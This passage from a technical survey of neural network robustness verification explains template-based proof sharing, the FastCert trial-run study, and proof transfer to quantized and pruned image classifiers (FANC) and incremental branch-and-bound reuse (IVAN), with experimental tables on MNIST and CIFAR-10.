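| MNIST, 9 × 500 | 66% | 95.3% | 93.0% | 2.70 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 × 200 | 29% | 42.2% | 33.7% | 3.28 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 500 | 28% | 46.2% | 34.2% | 5.48 | 4.48 |

The speed-ups range from 1.2 to 2. With 3×3 patches they were about 1.6 on MNIST and 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

CIFAR-10 gained less mainly because the verifier couldn't prove most of its patch queries. Any query that falls inside a template is proved, so a query the verifier can't prove never falls inside one and has to go through the whole network. The networks also classified only about 48% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

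The algorithm tests every patch position and combines the results only at the end. If a user only wants to know whether an image is provably robust, the verifier could stop at the first position where it can't prove robustness. On CIFAR-10, where about 70% of the images fail verification, stopping early might save more time than the templates do.

Fischer and colleagues also tried several templates per image, each made by changing only some of the pixels. Using two templates, one for the centre of the image and one for the border, raised the share of MNIST patches inside a template from 94.1% to 94.6%, but it also raised the time from 1.11 to 1.41 seconds. With four templates, one for each quarter of the image, the share reached 95.0%, but the time was 3.49 seconds, longer than the 2.14 seconds measured without templates in the same test. The extra templates added little coverage because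 a single template already covered nearly all the patches that the verifier could prove.

### Results for rotations

A rotation specification requires the network to give the same answer when the image is rotated by any angle in a range, such as −2 to 2 degrees. The possible images form a curve in pixel space, because each pixel of the rotated image is blended from neighbouring pixels of the original. No simple formula describes that curve exactly, so verifiers enclose it in a larger shape. Over a wide range of angles, a pixel near the edge of a stroke can go from black to white, and the enclosing shape becomes too loose for a proof. The standard remedy is to split the range into small pieces and prove each separately, which again produces many similar queries.

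Fischer and colleagues combined rotations of up to 2 degrees with contrast changes of up to 10% and brightness changes of up to 1%. They tested 100 MNIST images on the seven-layer network, with one template per image.

| Pieces r | Images proved robust | Pieces inside the template | Seconds without template | Seconds with template | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73% | 73.1% | 3.06 | 1.87 | 1.6 |
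| 6 | 91% | 91.0% | 9.29 | 3.81 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 93% | 94.2% | 20.64 | 7.48 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 95% | 94.9% | 38.50 | 13.38 | 2.9 |

Finer splitting makes the pieces easier to prove and lets more of them fit inside the template. Fischer and colleagues describe r as the number of pieces they split the rotation into. However, the time without a template grows almost thirteenfold between r = 4 and r = 10, so the number of queries probably grows much faster than r, perhaps because they split contrast and brightness as well.

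For patches, every region contains the original image, because the attacker may leave the pixels unchanged, so it makes sense to build the template around that image. A rotated image can be far from the original, even at 30 degrees. For rotations of up to 40 degrees in either direction, Fischer and colleagues therefore used several templates, each built around the image at a different angle. They split the range into 200 pieces. One template contained 38.0% of the pieces and reduced the time from 11.79 to 9.15 seconds. Two contained 41.1% and took 9.21 seconds. Three contained 58.5% and took 8.34 seconds, so using three templates was faster than using one.

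The verifier proved 82.1% of these pieces, but it proved all 200 for only 15% of the images. For the other images, the templates only helped it return "unknown" sooner.

Tighter enclosures would reduce the need for splitting. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) bounds each pixel with lines that can bend, while earlier methods used straight ones. For rotations, the advantage over straight lines kept growing up to 15 degrees. If verifiers need fewer pieces to cover the same range, the computation for a template is spread over fewer queries.

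### Sharing between images

In the experiments so far, each template applies to only one image. Fischer and colleagues also tried an offline variant, preparing templates from training images and using them for images the verifier has not yet seen. Only images of the same class can share a template, because the postcondition specifies the class.

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes how one proof can cover many queries. The verifier first proves local robustness around several thousand training images, one at a time. A program then groups similar abstract states and enlarges them into templates, which are shapes that each cover a whole group. An exact verifier checks that each template still leads to the right class. When a new image's abstract state falls inside one of these templates, the proof for that image is finished.

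This preparation takes several hours, and Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen put the highest speed-up at 1.21. Different images have much less in common than different patches on one image. Even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in at least one pixel, so local robustness regions with ε = 0.1 never overlap in the input space. Any overlap must arise inside the network, and nobody knows in advance whether the next image will resemble those used to make the templates.

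Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, BaVerLy, starts its shared proofs only once it has the images to be verified. It groups images that activate similar sets of neurons, bounds each one separately up to a middle layer, and verifies up to eight together from there. If the joint proof fails, the solver identifies one image that may not be robust. BaVerLy checks that image alone and continues with the others. Unlike the templates, BaVerLy works with a complete verifier, so every image eventually gets a definite answer.

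BaVerLy is built on the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. On sets of 100 images of the same class, it was on average 2.3 times as fast as that verifier. In the best case, for the digit 1 on a network with five layers of 100 neurons, the time fell from 23.6 to 5.8 hours. On the first 100 test images, which come from all ten classes and offer fewer good groups, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast.

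These speed-ups are larger than those of the offline templates, but the verifier being sped up is much slower. On one small convolutional network with ε = 0.1, BaVerLy cut the time for 100 digits from 27.9 hours to 19.3. It established that exactly 69 of the 88 correctly classified digits were robust. The zonotope method that Fischer and colleagues use could prove only 56 of them robust. Templates can make that method faster, but it would still return "unknown" for the other 13 robust digits.

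## When shared certificates save no time: the 2026 study

Fischer and colleagues measured their speed-ups for patches on networks they had trained to resist patches, with templates at layers they had picked by hand. In a paper at the 2026 International Static Analysis Symposium, Das and colleagues tested the approach on other networks. They found that a fixed choice of template layers often makes verification slower, and they traced much of the problem to neurons that are unstable in some queries and stable in others. They had little reason to be biased against the approach, since Gagandeep Singh is an author of both papers and developed FANC, the subject of the next section, with two of the 2026 paper's other authors, Shubham Ugare and Sasa Misailovic.

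### Why one template cannot hold every query

A query fits inside a template only if the template's interval for each neuron contains the query's interval. If a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 2 in the query, it has to range at least that far in the template, so the neuron is unstable there too. A template that contains many queries is therefore unstable at every neuron that is unstable in any of them:

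Unstable(T) ⊇ Unstable(Q_1) ∪ Unstable(Q_2) ∪ … ∪ Unstable(Q_m).

Each unstable neuron loosens the bounds on the output, and with enough of them the verifier can no longer prove the postcondition from the template.

A small example has three queries and a layer of five neurons. The intervals are the ranges of the neurons' inputs, and h1 to h5 are their outputs after ReLU. The postcondition is y ≥ 0, where y = h1 + h2 − h3.

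| Neuron | Query A | Query B | Query C | Smallest box around all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−1, 2] | [1, 3] | [1, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| 2 | [1, 3] | [−1, 2] | [1, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| 3 | [−4, −1] | [−3, −1] | [−2, 1] | [−4, 1] |
| 4 | [2, 4] | [1, 3] | [2, 3] | [1, 4] |
| 5 | [1, 2] | [1, 3] | [1, 2] | [1, 3] |

Each query has one unstable neuron, and interval bounds prove y ≥ 1 for each. The box around all three queries has three unstable neurons. In that box, h1 and h2 can both be 0 while h3 is 1, so the bound drops to y ≥ −1 and the proof fails. A box around any two of the queries still gives y ≥ 0, which is just enough for the proof.

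Das and colleagues measure this effect with "jointly stable neurons", the fraction of a layer's neurons that are stable in at least a share p of the queries. In the example, only neurons 4 and 5 are stable in all three queries, so the value at p = 100% is 40%. The other three neurons are each stable in two of the three queries, so the value at p = 2/3 is 100%. A steep drop as p rises means that different neurons are unstable in different queries. If neuron 1 were the only unstable neuron in every query, the value would be 80% for every p above zero, and a template for all three queries would need only one unstable neuron.

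At p = 100%, the measure is an upper bound on the share of stable neurons in any template that contains every query. The actual share can be lower, because a neuron that is always active in one query and always inactive in another must be unstable in a template that contains both. Das and colleagues saw no such case in their experiments. Below 100%, the measure is only a rough guide. In the example, all five neurons count as jointly stable at p = 2/3, yet a box around any two of the queries has two unstable neurons.

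### Layers, datasets and training

For their main comparison, Das and colleagues trained networks with seven layers of 200 neurons on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using six methods. One was standard training, and another, PGD, trains on images that an attack has altered. The other four (SABR, TAPS, CURE and, for patches, CPD) are forms of certified training, which uses a verifier's bounds during training so that the finished network is easier to verify.

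They generated three kinds of query for each image:

- 1,000 queries that each let between 1 and 30 randomly chosen pixels take any value
- one query for each position of a 2×2 patch
- for MNIST, small changes of rotation, contrast and brightness, with the range of each split into r pieces

The last kind produces r³ queries, from 64 at r = 4 to 1,000 at r = 10. This is why the running times that Fischer and colleagues reported for rotations grow steeply.

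The 2026 study used 100 images per network and one template per layer. Subsumption rates were higher at later layers, as Fischer and colleagues had also found. At the first layer, the share of jointly stable neurons usually fell quickly as p rose, and very few queries fitted inside the template. Networks with standard or PGD training generally had lower rates than those with certified training. On MNIST the difference was clearest in the early layers, but on CIFAR-10 it persisted through the whole network. Rates also varied among certified training methods. At the second layer on MNIST, about 80% of the random-pixel queries fitted inside the template for TAPS and less than 60% for CPD. Trends were similar for patches and rotations.

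Certified training probably helps in part because it leaves fewer unstable neurons. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) estimated their number by feeding a network 50 randomly altered copies of an image and counting the neurons that switched between active and inactive. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, interval-bound training left about a third as many as a strong form of adversarial training. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) proposes that training pushes neurons toward being always inactive because such neurons have tighter interval bounds. Too many inactive neurons waste the network's capacity. Certified training also lowers accuracy, at least on harder images. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Mao and colleagues, the most accurate certified network for ε = 2/255 classified 78.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 91.3% with standard training.

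Joint stability doesn't explain every result. In the early layers of the standard and PGD networks for CIFAR-10, many neurons were jointly stable, but few queries fitted inside the template. A neuron is stable if its input interval stays on one side of zero. If the interval is [1, 2] for one query and [5, 6] for another, the neuron is stable in both, but a template with the interval [0.5, 3] contains only the first. Das and colleagues suggest that the early layers of these networks discard too little detail for the intervals to be similar across queries, and that CIFAR-10's more complicated images make this worse.

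The CURE network for MNIST is a milder exception. Its joint stability dropped at the strictest values of p, but 60% to 80% of queries fitted from the second layer onwards. A template can save time without holding every query, so low stability at p = 100% doesn't rule out using one.

### FastCert's trial run

Since the best layer varies so much, Das and colleagues built FastCert, a tool that tests templates on a sample of the queries before using them. For each image it works as follows:

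1. At each layer where a saving is possible at all, build sets of one, two and four templates.
2. Propagate 200 sample queries to the layer and count how many fall inside a template. This gives an estimate of the subsumption rate ρ.
3. Compare the estimate with the rate at which templates break even.
4. Among the sets that pass, keep the one with the highest subsumption rate for that layer. If no set passes at any layer, verify the image without templates.

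The break-even rate comes from setting the speed-up in the previous section's formula to 1. With the same symbols, it is

ρ_min = (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k).

The bracketed term is the time spent making and checking the templates, as a share of the ordinary running time. In the patch experiment by Fischer and colleagues, this was about 5%. With that overhead, a template at the second layer of a seven-layer network would save as much time as it takes up if 7% of the queries fell inside it. At the sixth layer, 35% of the queries would have to fall inside the template, because each match would skip only one layer.

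Das and colleagues chose 200 samples because estimates from fewer than about 150 varied considerably. In rare cases the true rate is so close to the threshold that even 600 samples are too few to decide, but in those cases the template would save or waste very little time.

The trial run tests each layer on all 200 samples, including queries that a template at an earlier layer would already have proved. A later template can therefore pass the test even if it proves almost no additional queries. For one typical MNIST image, FastCert put two templates each at the second and third layers and one each at the fourth and fifth.

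### 750,000 queries per network

For their main test, Das and colleagues chose robustness against an attacker who may change any three pixels to any values, because this task produces huge numbers of related queries. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, too many to check one by one. But if a network is robust when 30 particular pixels all vary freely, it is also robust to changes in any three of those 30.

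Two existing tools, Calzone and its successor CoVerD, use this to make fewer queries. They pick a collection of larger pixel sets, called a covering design, so that any three pixels appear together in at least one set. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the principle with seven points and seven sets of three that together contain all 21 pairs. When the verifier can't prove a set, the tool splits it into smaller ones. For one MNIST image and an attacker with four pixels, CoVerD started with 292,561 sets averaging 34 pixels and called its verifier 659,326 times.

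Das and colleagues used up to 75,000 of these queries for each of ten images, or up to 750,000 per network. They compared FastCert without templates to FastCert with a fixed policy from earlier work, which places one template at each of the second and third layers. They made 48 comparisons, covering six networks for each of two datasets, two query generators and two kinds of abstract state (zonotopes and boxes). The following results are for Calzone's queries with zonotopes; a speed-up below 1 means that templates made verification slower.

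| Network | Queries proved | Subsumption rate, fixed policy | Subsumption rate, FastCert | Speed-up, fixed policy | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CPD medium | 92.4% | 57.8% | 85.2% | 1.28 | 1.41 |
| MNIST, CPD large | 88.4% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, CPD convolutional | 84.5% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| MNIST, CURE | 44.5% | 43.7% | 85.3% | 1.12 | 1.24 |
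| MNIST, PGD | 92.6% | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| MNIST, standard | 96.5% | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, CPD medium | 97.6% | 43.1% | 60.9% | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-10, CPD large | 95.2% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, CPD convolutional | 85.3% | 58.5% | 84.5% | 1.01 | 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, CURE | 94.8% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 58.1% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
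| CIFAR-10, standard | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The subsumption rates in this table are probably shares of the proved queries. They can't be shares of all queries, because every query inside a template is proved, and for the CURE network on MNIST the rate is 85.3% although the verifier proved only 44.5% of the queries. Shares of the proved queries also fit the modest speed-up for that network better.

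On the PGD network for MNIST, the speedup depended on the choice of layer. Almost no queries fitted inside a template at the second and third layers, so the fixed policy slowed verification down. FastCert found layers where most queries did fit and made verification 17% faster. The speedup also depended on the kind of abstract state. With zonotopes, templates sped up verification of the standard MNIST network by a third, although it had not been trained for robustness. With boxes, no query on the same network fell inside a template, and FastCert ran at 0.98 times the normal speed.

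Over all 48 comparisons, the fixed policy ranged from a 14% slowdown to a speed-up of 1.91, while FastCert's largest speed-up was 2.10. FastCert was faster than the fixed policy in 46 cases, tied in one and was slightly slower in one. On average it was 1.13 times as fast. An abstract on a university page for the work by Das and colleagues gives this average as 1.3, but the individual results average to 1.13. Where templates did not help, FastCert was on average 1.6% slower because of its trial run, while the fixed policy was 10.1% slower.

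Across the 48 results, the average speed-up over using no templates was about 1.24 for FastCert and 1.09 for the fixed policy. The gains were concentrated in a few networks. FastCert gained less than 10% in 25 of the 48 cases, and on CIFAR-10 only the two fully connected CPD networks gained more than that. FastCert's most dependable benefit is that it reduces the time spent trying templates to almost nothing.

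### Convolutional networks and the limits of the test

On the convolutional networks, FastCert never gained more than 8%, although many queries fell inside templates. On CIFAR-10 with Calzone and zonotopes, at least 72% of all queries ended early, but this saved only about 7% of the time. As Fischer and colleagues had expected, templates help only at the fully connected layers near the end, after the verifier has already processed the slow convolutional layers. FastCert's break-even formula assumes that every layer takes the same time, so it overestimates what a late template saves in such a network. FastCert did worse than the fixed policy only once, on a convolutional network, and Das and colleagues suggest using a separate time for each layer in the formula.

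The largest network in the test had 8,448 neurons. A deeper network would leave more layers to skip after a match, but these experiments don't show whether its queries would fit inside templates early enough to save much time. Das and colleagues also left the SABR and TAPS networks out of the main test, because their verifier could prove far fewer of the covering-design queries on them. TAPS had one of the better early-layer subsumption rates in the first comparison, so a good rate on queries with up to 30 free pixels may be a poor guide to larger sets, which can have 100 or more.

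The figures also don't describe the full running time of Calzone or CoVerD. Those tools normally use a verifier based on linear bounds, and call an exact solver for the smallest sets that the verifier can't prove. Das and colleagues ran the test with only zonotopes and boxes, and without the exact solver. They left out linear bounds because a verifier based on them took about eight times as long as zonotopes on one MNIST network, without templates.

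Other improvements to few-pixel verification have brought larger gains. When CoVerD checks a set of 34 pixels, it lets all 34 change at once, although the attacker may change only three or four. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, calculate bounds that account for this limit. On CoVerD's hardest benchmarks, these bounds made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, split the problem differently, for example by requiring that at least two of the changed pixels lie in a given set. Against an attacker who can change five pixels, their tool proved 641 of 740 cases within half an hour each, while CoVerD proved 100.

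Das and colleagues did not test templates on either kind of query. Tighter input regions should produce smaller abstract states, which fit inside a template more easily. But when a method needs fewer queries per image, there are also fewer chances to reuse a template and make up for the time spent creating it.

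## FANC: carrying proofs over to quantized and pruned networks

A template holds for one fixed set of weights, and few networks in use keep theirs for long. Engineers usually compress a network before they put it on a small device, and they change it again when its inputs start to differ from the training data. Three kinds of change are common:

- Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. In the scheme tested below, all weights in a layer share a scale s, and the file keeps only a whole number q for each weight, which stands for s·q. With s = 0.01, the weight 1.237 becomes 124, or 1.24.
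- Pruning removes the weights closest to zero.
- Fine-tuning continues the training, often on new data, and shifts many weights slightly.

Programmers already reuse old proofs when they edit ordinary software. But Das and colleagues point out that an edit usually changes a small part of a program, while an update to a network changes weights in many layers at once, so none of the old proof's bounds is certain to hold.

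Weights can change without anyone intending it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines llama.cpp, a program that quantizes and runs language models. Under its default settings, two people who quantize the same model on different machines can get slightly different weights. Language models are far larger than the networks in this section, but if two copies of a small network differed in this way, a proof about one would not automatically apply to the other.

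### Two earlier conditions for reuse

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, keep the abstract states S_1, …, S_n from the old proof, one for each layer. Under their simplest condition, the new network meets the specification if its first layer maps the input region into S_1, each later layer maps the old state before it into the old state after it, and the last layer gives only acceptable outputs. Each of these checks involves one layer, so an exact solver can handle it, and all the checks can run at the same time. The checks often succeed because abstract states tend to be much larger than necessary. In one small example, the old proof bounds a neuron by 12, while its true maximum is 6.2, even over a slightly larger input region. Cheng and Yan tested the method on a model car that follows a track by camera, splitting the network into two parts instead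 of single layers. For four fine-tuned versions, the longer of the two checks took between 4% and 38% of the original verification time. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, so the proof starts from a box of neuron values and not from camera images.

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) replaces every weight with an interval and verifies this "interval network" once. The proof then covers any update that leaves each weight inside its interval. In the first section's example, let the output be y = h1 − w·h2, with w anywhere between 1 and 1.5. If the unstable neuron is active, y = (1 − w)·x1 + (1 + w)·x2, which is never below −0.5. If it is inactive, y = x1 + x2, which is never negative. This one proof covers the change from 1 to 1.1 and every other value up to 1.5. Wei and Liu tested intervals on a small network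 that predicts a person's movements and keeps learning as it runs. Verifying it from scratch after each update took 11.6 seconds on average. Reusing the previous split of the input region cut this to 3.9 seconds, and adding intervals cut it to 0.43. The verified share of the region fell only from 93.7% to 93.1%, but the updates were tiny. Larger updates would need wider intervals, which give looser bounds.

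### The old template as a guess

Both conditions depend on the old proof having enough slack to absorb the change. Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, ask less of it. Their tool, FANC, takes the templates from the original network and does the following:

1. **Make templates on the original network.** Cut the image into squares. For each square, find a large ε for which the verifier can prove robustness when only the pixels in that square change, each by at most ε. The box around the resulting zonotope at layer k is a template.
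2. **Adjust them.** Run the unaltered image through the first k layers of the changed network. Draw a box of radius d around the resulting point, and enlarge each template just enough to include that box.
3. **Prove them again.** Propagate each adjusted template through the remaining layers of the changed network. Discard any template from which the verifier can't prove the postcondition.
4. **Test the queries.** Propagate each query through the first k layers of the changed network. If the result lies inside a surviving template, the query is proved. Otherwise the verifier continues to the output as usual.

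The old template is only a good guess about where a provable box might lie. The result does not depend on the template's old proof, because the third step redoes that proof with the new weights, and the fourth step also uses only the new weights. If the second step enlarges a template too much, the template fails the third step. As in proof sharing on a single network, this failure only takes extra time, and FANC loses no proofs.

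Guessing saves time because making a template is slow. The search for ε typically takes five to ten attempts, and each one goes through the entire network. Adjusting an existing template takes only one ordinary run on a single image, and proving it again takes one pass through the later layers.

### An example with two neurons

Ugare and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs. Its two hidden neurons receive

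x3 = 5·x1 + 5·x2

x4 = 5·x1 − 5·x2.

After the ReLUs, an output layer computes two scores, and the postcondition is that the first exceeds the second. The template is the box with x3 in [0.5, 3.5] and x4 in [−2, 1]. Each of the three queries is a small box of inputs.

In network a, the weight from x1 to x3 is 4 instead of 5. FANC propagates the template through a's output layer and finds that the first score is still higher. All three queries produce ranges inside the template, so the template needs no changes. The verifier has propagated three queries through the first layer and one template through the rest, instead of three queries through the whole network.

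In network b, the same weight is 6. The old template still leads to the right class, but one query no longer fits inside it. Let b compute x3 = 6·x1 + 5·x2 and x4 = 5·x1 − 6·x2, where the −6 is illustrative.

| Query: x1 and x2 | x3, original | x4, original | x3, network b | x4, network b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.1] and [0.3, 0.4] | [1.5, 2.5] | [−2, −1] | [1.5, 2.6] | [−2.4, −1.3] |
| [0.05, 0.15] and [0.15, 0.25] | [1, 2] | [−1, 0] | [1.05, 2.15] | [−1.25, −0.15] |
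| [0.2, 0.25] and [0.25, 0.3] | [2.25, 2.75] | [−0.5, 0] | [2.45, 3] | [−0.8, −0.25] |

On the original network, the first query's range for x4 reached the template's lower bound of −2. On b it extends to −2.4. FANC therefore runs the centre of that query, (0.05, 0.35), through b's first layer, which gives x3 = 2.05 and x4 = −1.85. With d = 0.6, the box around this point has x3 in [1.45, 2.65] and x4 in [−2.45, −1.25]. The smallest box containing both this box and the template has x3 in [0.5, 3.5], as before, and x4 in [−2.45, 1]. All three queries now fit, but FANC must still prove the postcondition from the wider box before using it.

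Ugare and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger networks, where a query typically stays inside the old template along most neurons and extends beyond it along a few. In their experiments, the average speed-up was 1.5x with the adjustment and 1.26x without it.

### Measuring how far a network has moved

Transfer should work best when the two networks compute similar values. For an input X, Ugare and colleagues define the distance at layer k as

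δ_k(X) = ‖N_k(X) − N′_k(X)‖ / ‖N_k(X)‖,

where N_k(X) and N′_k(X) are the values that the original and the changed network compute at that layer. In the experiments, ‖·‖ is the maximum norm. At the centre of the first query above, the original gives (2, −1.5) and b gives (2.05, −1.85). The largest difference is 0.35, so the distance is 0.35/2 = 0.175. The overall distance c is the largest δ_k(X) over all layers and a set of sample images.

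Because c is computed from samples, the networks may differ by more at other points in a query's region, as Ugare and colleagues acknowledge. This doesn't affect soundness, which depends on the new proof of each template. Computing c takes almost no time, so a developer can use it to guess whether FANC is worth trying.

A bound on the difference between two networks' outputs can transfer a robustness proof from one to the other, but only if the bound holds at every point in the region. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) contains a theorem of this kind for pruning. If the pruned network's scores differ from the original's by at most τ throughout the region, the margins differ by at most 2τ, so the original is robust if the pruned network's margin always exceeds 2τ. Someone must first prove the bound τ for the entire region,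 which is itself a verification problem. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) provides a weaker guarantee. It certifies, with a chosen level of confidence, that a compressed network behaves like the original.

### Quantized networks

Ugare and colleagues tested four image classifiers. Two have seven fully connected layers of 200 neurons each, one for the MNIST digits and one for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The other two are convolutional, with 2,456 neurons for MNIST and 8,960 for CIFAR-10. They quantized each network to 16-bit floating-point numbers (float16), 16-bit integers (int16) and 8-bit integers (int8). The software converts the stored numbers back to floating point before it calculates, so these results don't cover chips that calculate directly in integers.

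For 25 images per network, they generated queries for five kinds of attack:

- a 2×2 patch in every position
- 1,000 random sets of three pixels, which may take any values
- all 1,140 sets of three pixels from a 5×4 block in the centre
- rotation by up to 5 degrees, for MNIST only
- brightening of pixels that are already bright, for MNIST only

Compared with the same zonotope verifier without templates, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast, with a median of 1.55. The best result was for brightening on the fully connected MNIST network in float16, where the time per image fell from 38.1 to 9.2 seconds. These are the results for patches:

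| Network | Format | Distance c | Queries inside a template | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | float16 | 0.0000002 | 99% | 2.25 |
| | int16 | 0.000002 | 99% | 2.24 |
| | int8 | 0.038 | 91% | 2.63 |
| MNIST, convolutional | float16 | 0.0000024 | 71% | 1.41 |
| | int16 | 0.000012 | 70% | 1.40 |
| | int8 | 0.116 | 68% | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | float16 | 0.0023 | 88% | 1.64 |
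| | int16 | 0.078 | 86% | 1.47 |
| | int8 | 0.23 | 54% | 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | float16 | 0.000079 | 59% | 1.41 |
| | int16 | 0.00074 | 53% | 1.39 |
| | int8 | 0.036 | 46% | 1.28 |

On the fully connected MNIST network, int8 has a larger speed-up than float16 even though fewer queries fit, so small differences in the last column probably don't mean much.

The speed-ups exclude the time spent making the templates, which was 7 to 32 seconds per image. If a developer verifies the original network and one quantized version, and that time is included, the overall speed-up ranges from 0.99 to 2.35 across the 48 combinations of network, format and attack, with a median of about 1.3. Part of that gain comes from using the templates on the original network, which is proof sharing and involves no transfer to another network.

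Instead of transferring templates, a developer could make new ones for each quantized network. If that takes as long as it did for the original network, the fully connected MNIST network in int8 would need 11.2 seconds for the templates and 11.5 for the patch queries, compared with 30.3 seconds without templates. That is a speed-up of 1.3, while transfer gives 2.6. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, making new templates would take almost exactly as much time as they save, so the whole speed-up of 1.28 depends on reusing the old ones.

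Using several templates per image also helps more here than on a single network, where Fischer and colleagues found that extra templates mostly added time. If one template fails its new proof, another may pass. For the random pixel sets on the fully connected MNIST network in int8, the share of queries inside a template rose from 73% with one template to 98% with several, and verification became 1.64 times as fast.

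### Pruned networks

To test pruning, Ugare and colleagues removed a tenth of the weights at a time, starting with the smallest in each layer, until 90% were gone. In the convolutional networks, they pruned only the fully connected layers. They checked every 2×2 patch on 10 images, using one set of templates for the original network and all nine pruned versions. The highest speed-up was 2.8× and the median was 1.48×.

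| Weights removed | MNIST, fully connected | MNIST, convolutional | CIFAR-10, fully connected | CIFAR-10, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.80 | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 30% | 2.75 | 1.53 | 1.71 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 2.78 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| 70% | 1.09 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.97 | 1.36 | 1.27 | 1.40 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.31 |

Counting the time for the templates, verifying all ten versions of a network was between 1.36 and 1.73 times as fast as without FANC.

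On the fully connected MNIST network, the templates keep almost their full benefit until 60% of the weights are gone, then suddenly lose it. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the benefit declines gradually. The templates still work there, but they save less time because the ordinary verifier's time falls from 81 to 49 seconds per image as the network gets sparser, while FANC's stays between 41 and 45 seconds.

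The distance c partly predicts these failures, but no single threshold works for every network. After 70% pruning, both MNIST networks are at a distance of 0.16 from their originals, yet the fully connected one has lost nearly all of its speed-up and the convolutional one has lost none. Within one network, c is a better guide. The fully connected CIFAR-10 network has a distance of 0.23 in int8 and 0.3 after 90% pruning, and its patch speed-ups are almost the same, at 1.13 and 1.16. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) reuses parts of a complete verifier's proof and found that more of those parts survived quantization than pruning, though the two were tested on different networks.

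### Where transfer stops paying

FANC's clearest failure among the quantized networks is the fully connected CIFAR-10 network in int8. For the random pixel sets, FANC took exactly as long as the ordinary verifier, and only 28% of the adjusted templates passed their new proof. Ugare and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the original and quantized networks. They report that distance as 1.92 in the text and 0.23 in the table, but even the smaller figure is the largest for any quantized network.

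Distance doesn't explain every lost template, however. On the fully connected MNIST network, float16 changes the values by less than one part in a million, but a quarter of the templates failed. Slightly fewer failed in int8, where the distance is far larger. More likely causes are the enlargement in the second step and the conversion from zonotope to box. Fischer and colleagues shrink each box until its proof succeeds, but the published algorithm for FANC's templates has no such step, so some of these boxes may have been unprovable on the original network too.

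Like proof sharing, FANC gives no overall speed-up for ordinary local robustness, which has only one query per image. The choice of networks also favours the method. Ugare and colleagues trained all four to resist patches, and Das and colleagues later measured their largest gains from templates with this kind of training. Ugare and colleagues left out networks without robust training because the verifier failed on most queries even before compression.

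Compression can also destroy a network's robustness, and then no robustness proof can carry over. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) presents a training method that keeps a network's provable accuracy high after pruning or quantization.

FANC also can't prove more than the verifier it uses. If the zonotope method returns "unknown" for a query on the changed network, the query stays unknown, however good the templates are. A complete verifier could settle it, but templates don't record which neurons such a verifier split.

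## IVAN and learned conflicts: reusing the search of a complete verifier

A complete verifier may have to split a single local robustness query into hundreds of cases to settle it, and the record of that search can shorten the next one. The record shows which neurons the verifier split on, how much each split improved the bounds, and which combinations of neuron phases (active or inactive) cannot occur in a counterexample.

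In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) reuse the splits when a network's weights change. Their tool, IVAN, works with most branch-and-bound verifiers. The old and new networks must have the same architecture, but the weights may differ in every layer.

### The specification tree

IVAN stores the search as a specification tree, which is the branch-and-bound tree from the first section with the lower bound on the margin kept at every node, not just at the leaves. Each node is a specification whose precondition includes the neuron phases fixed on the path from the root to that node.

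The splits refer to neurons rather than weights, so the same tree can be used for any network with that architecture. The leaves of any such tree together cover every input, even if the splits are badly chosen. IVAN can therefore rearrange the tree freely without risking a false proof, as long as it bounds every leaf again with the new weights.

The example in the IVAN paper has two inputs between 0 and 1, four ReLU neurons r1 to r4 and the postcondition that the output is at least −14. On the original network, the first lower bound on the margin is −7, so the verifier starts splitting. It finishes with a tree of nine nodes, which means nine boundings (calculations of a lower bound) and four branchings (choices of a neuron to split). On a changed network, a search from scratch builds the same tree and does the same amount of work. IVAN's techniques reduce it as follows:

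| Technique | Starting point on the changed network | Boundings | Branchings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The original query | 9 | 4 |
| Reuse | The five leaves of the old tree | 5 | 0 |
| Reorder | The original query, splitting first on the neurons that helped most | 5 | 2 |
| Prune and reuse | The three leaves left after removing an unhelpful split | 3 | 0 |

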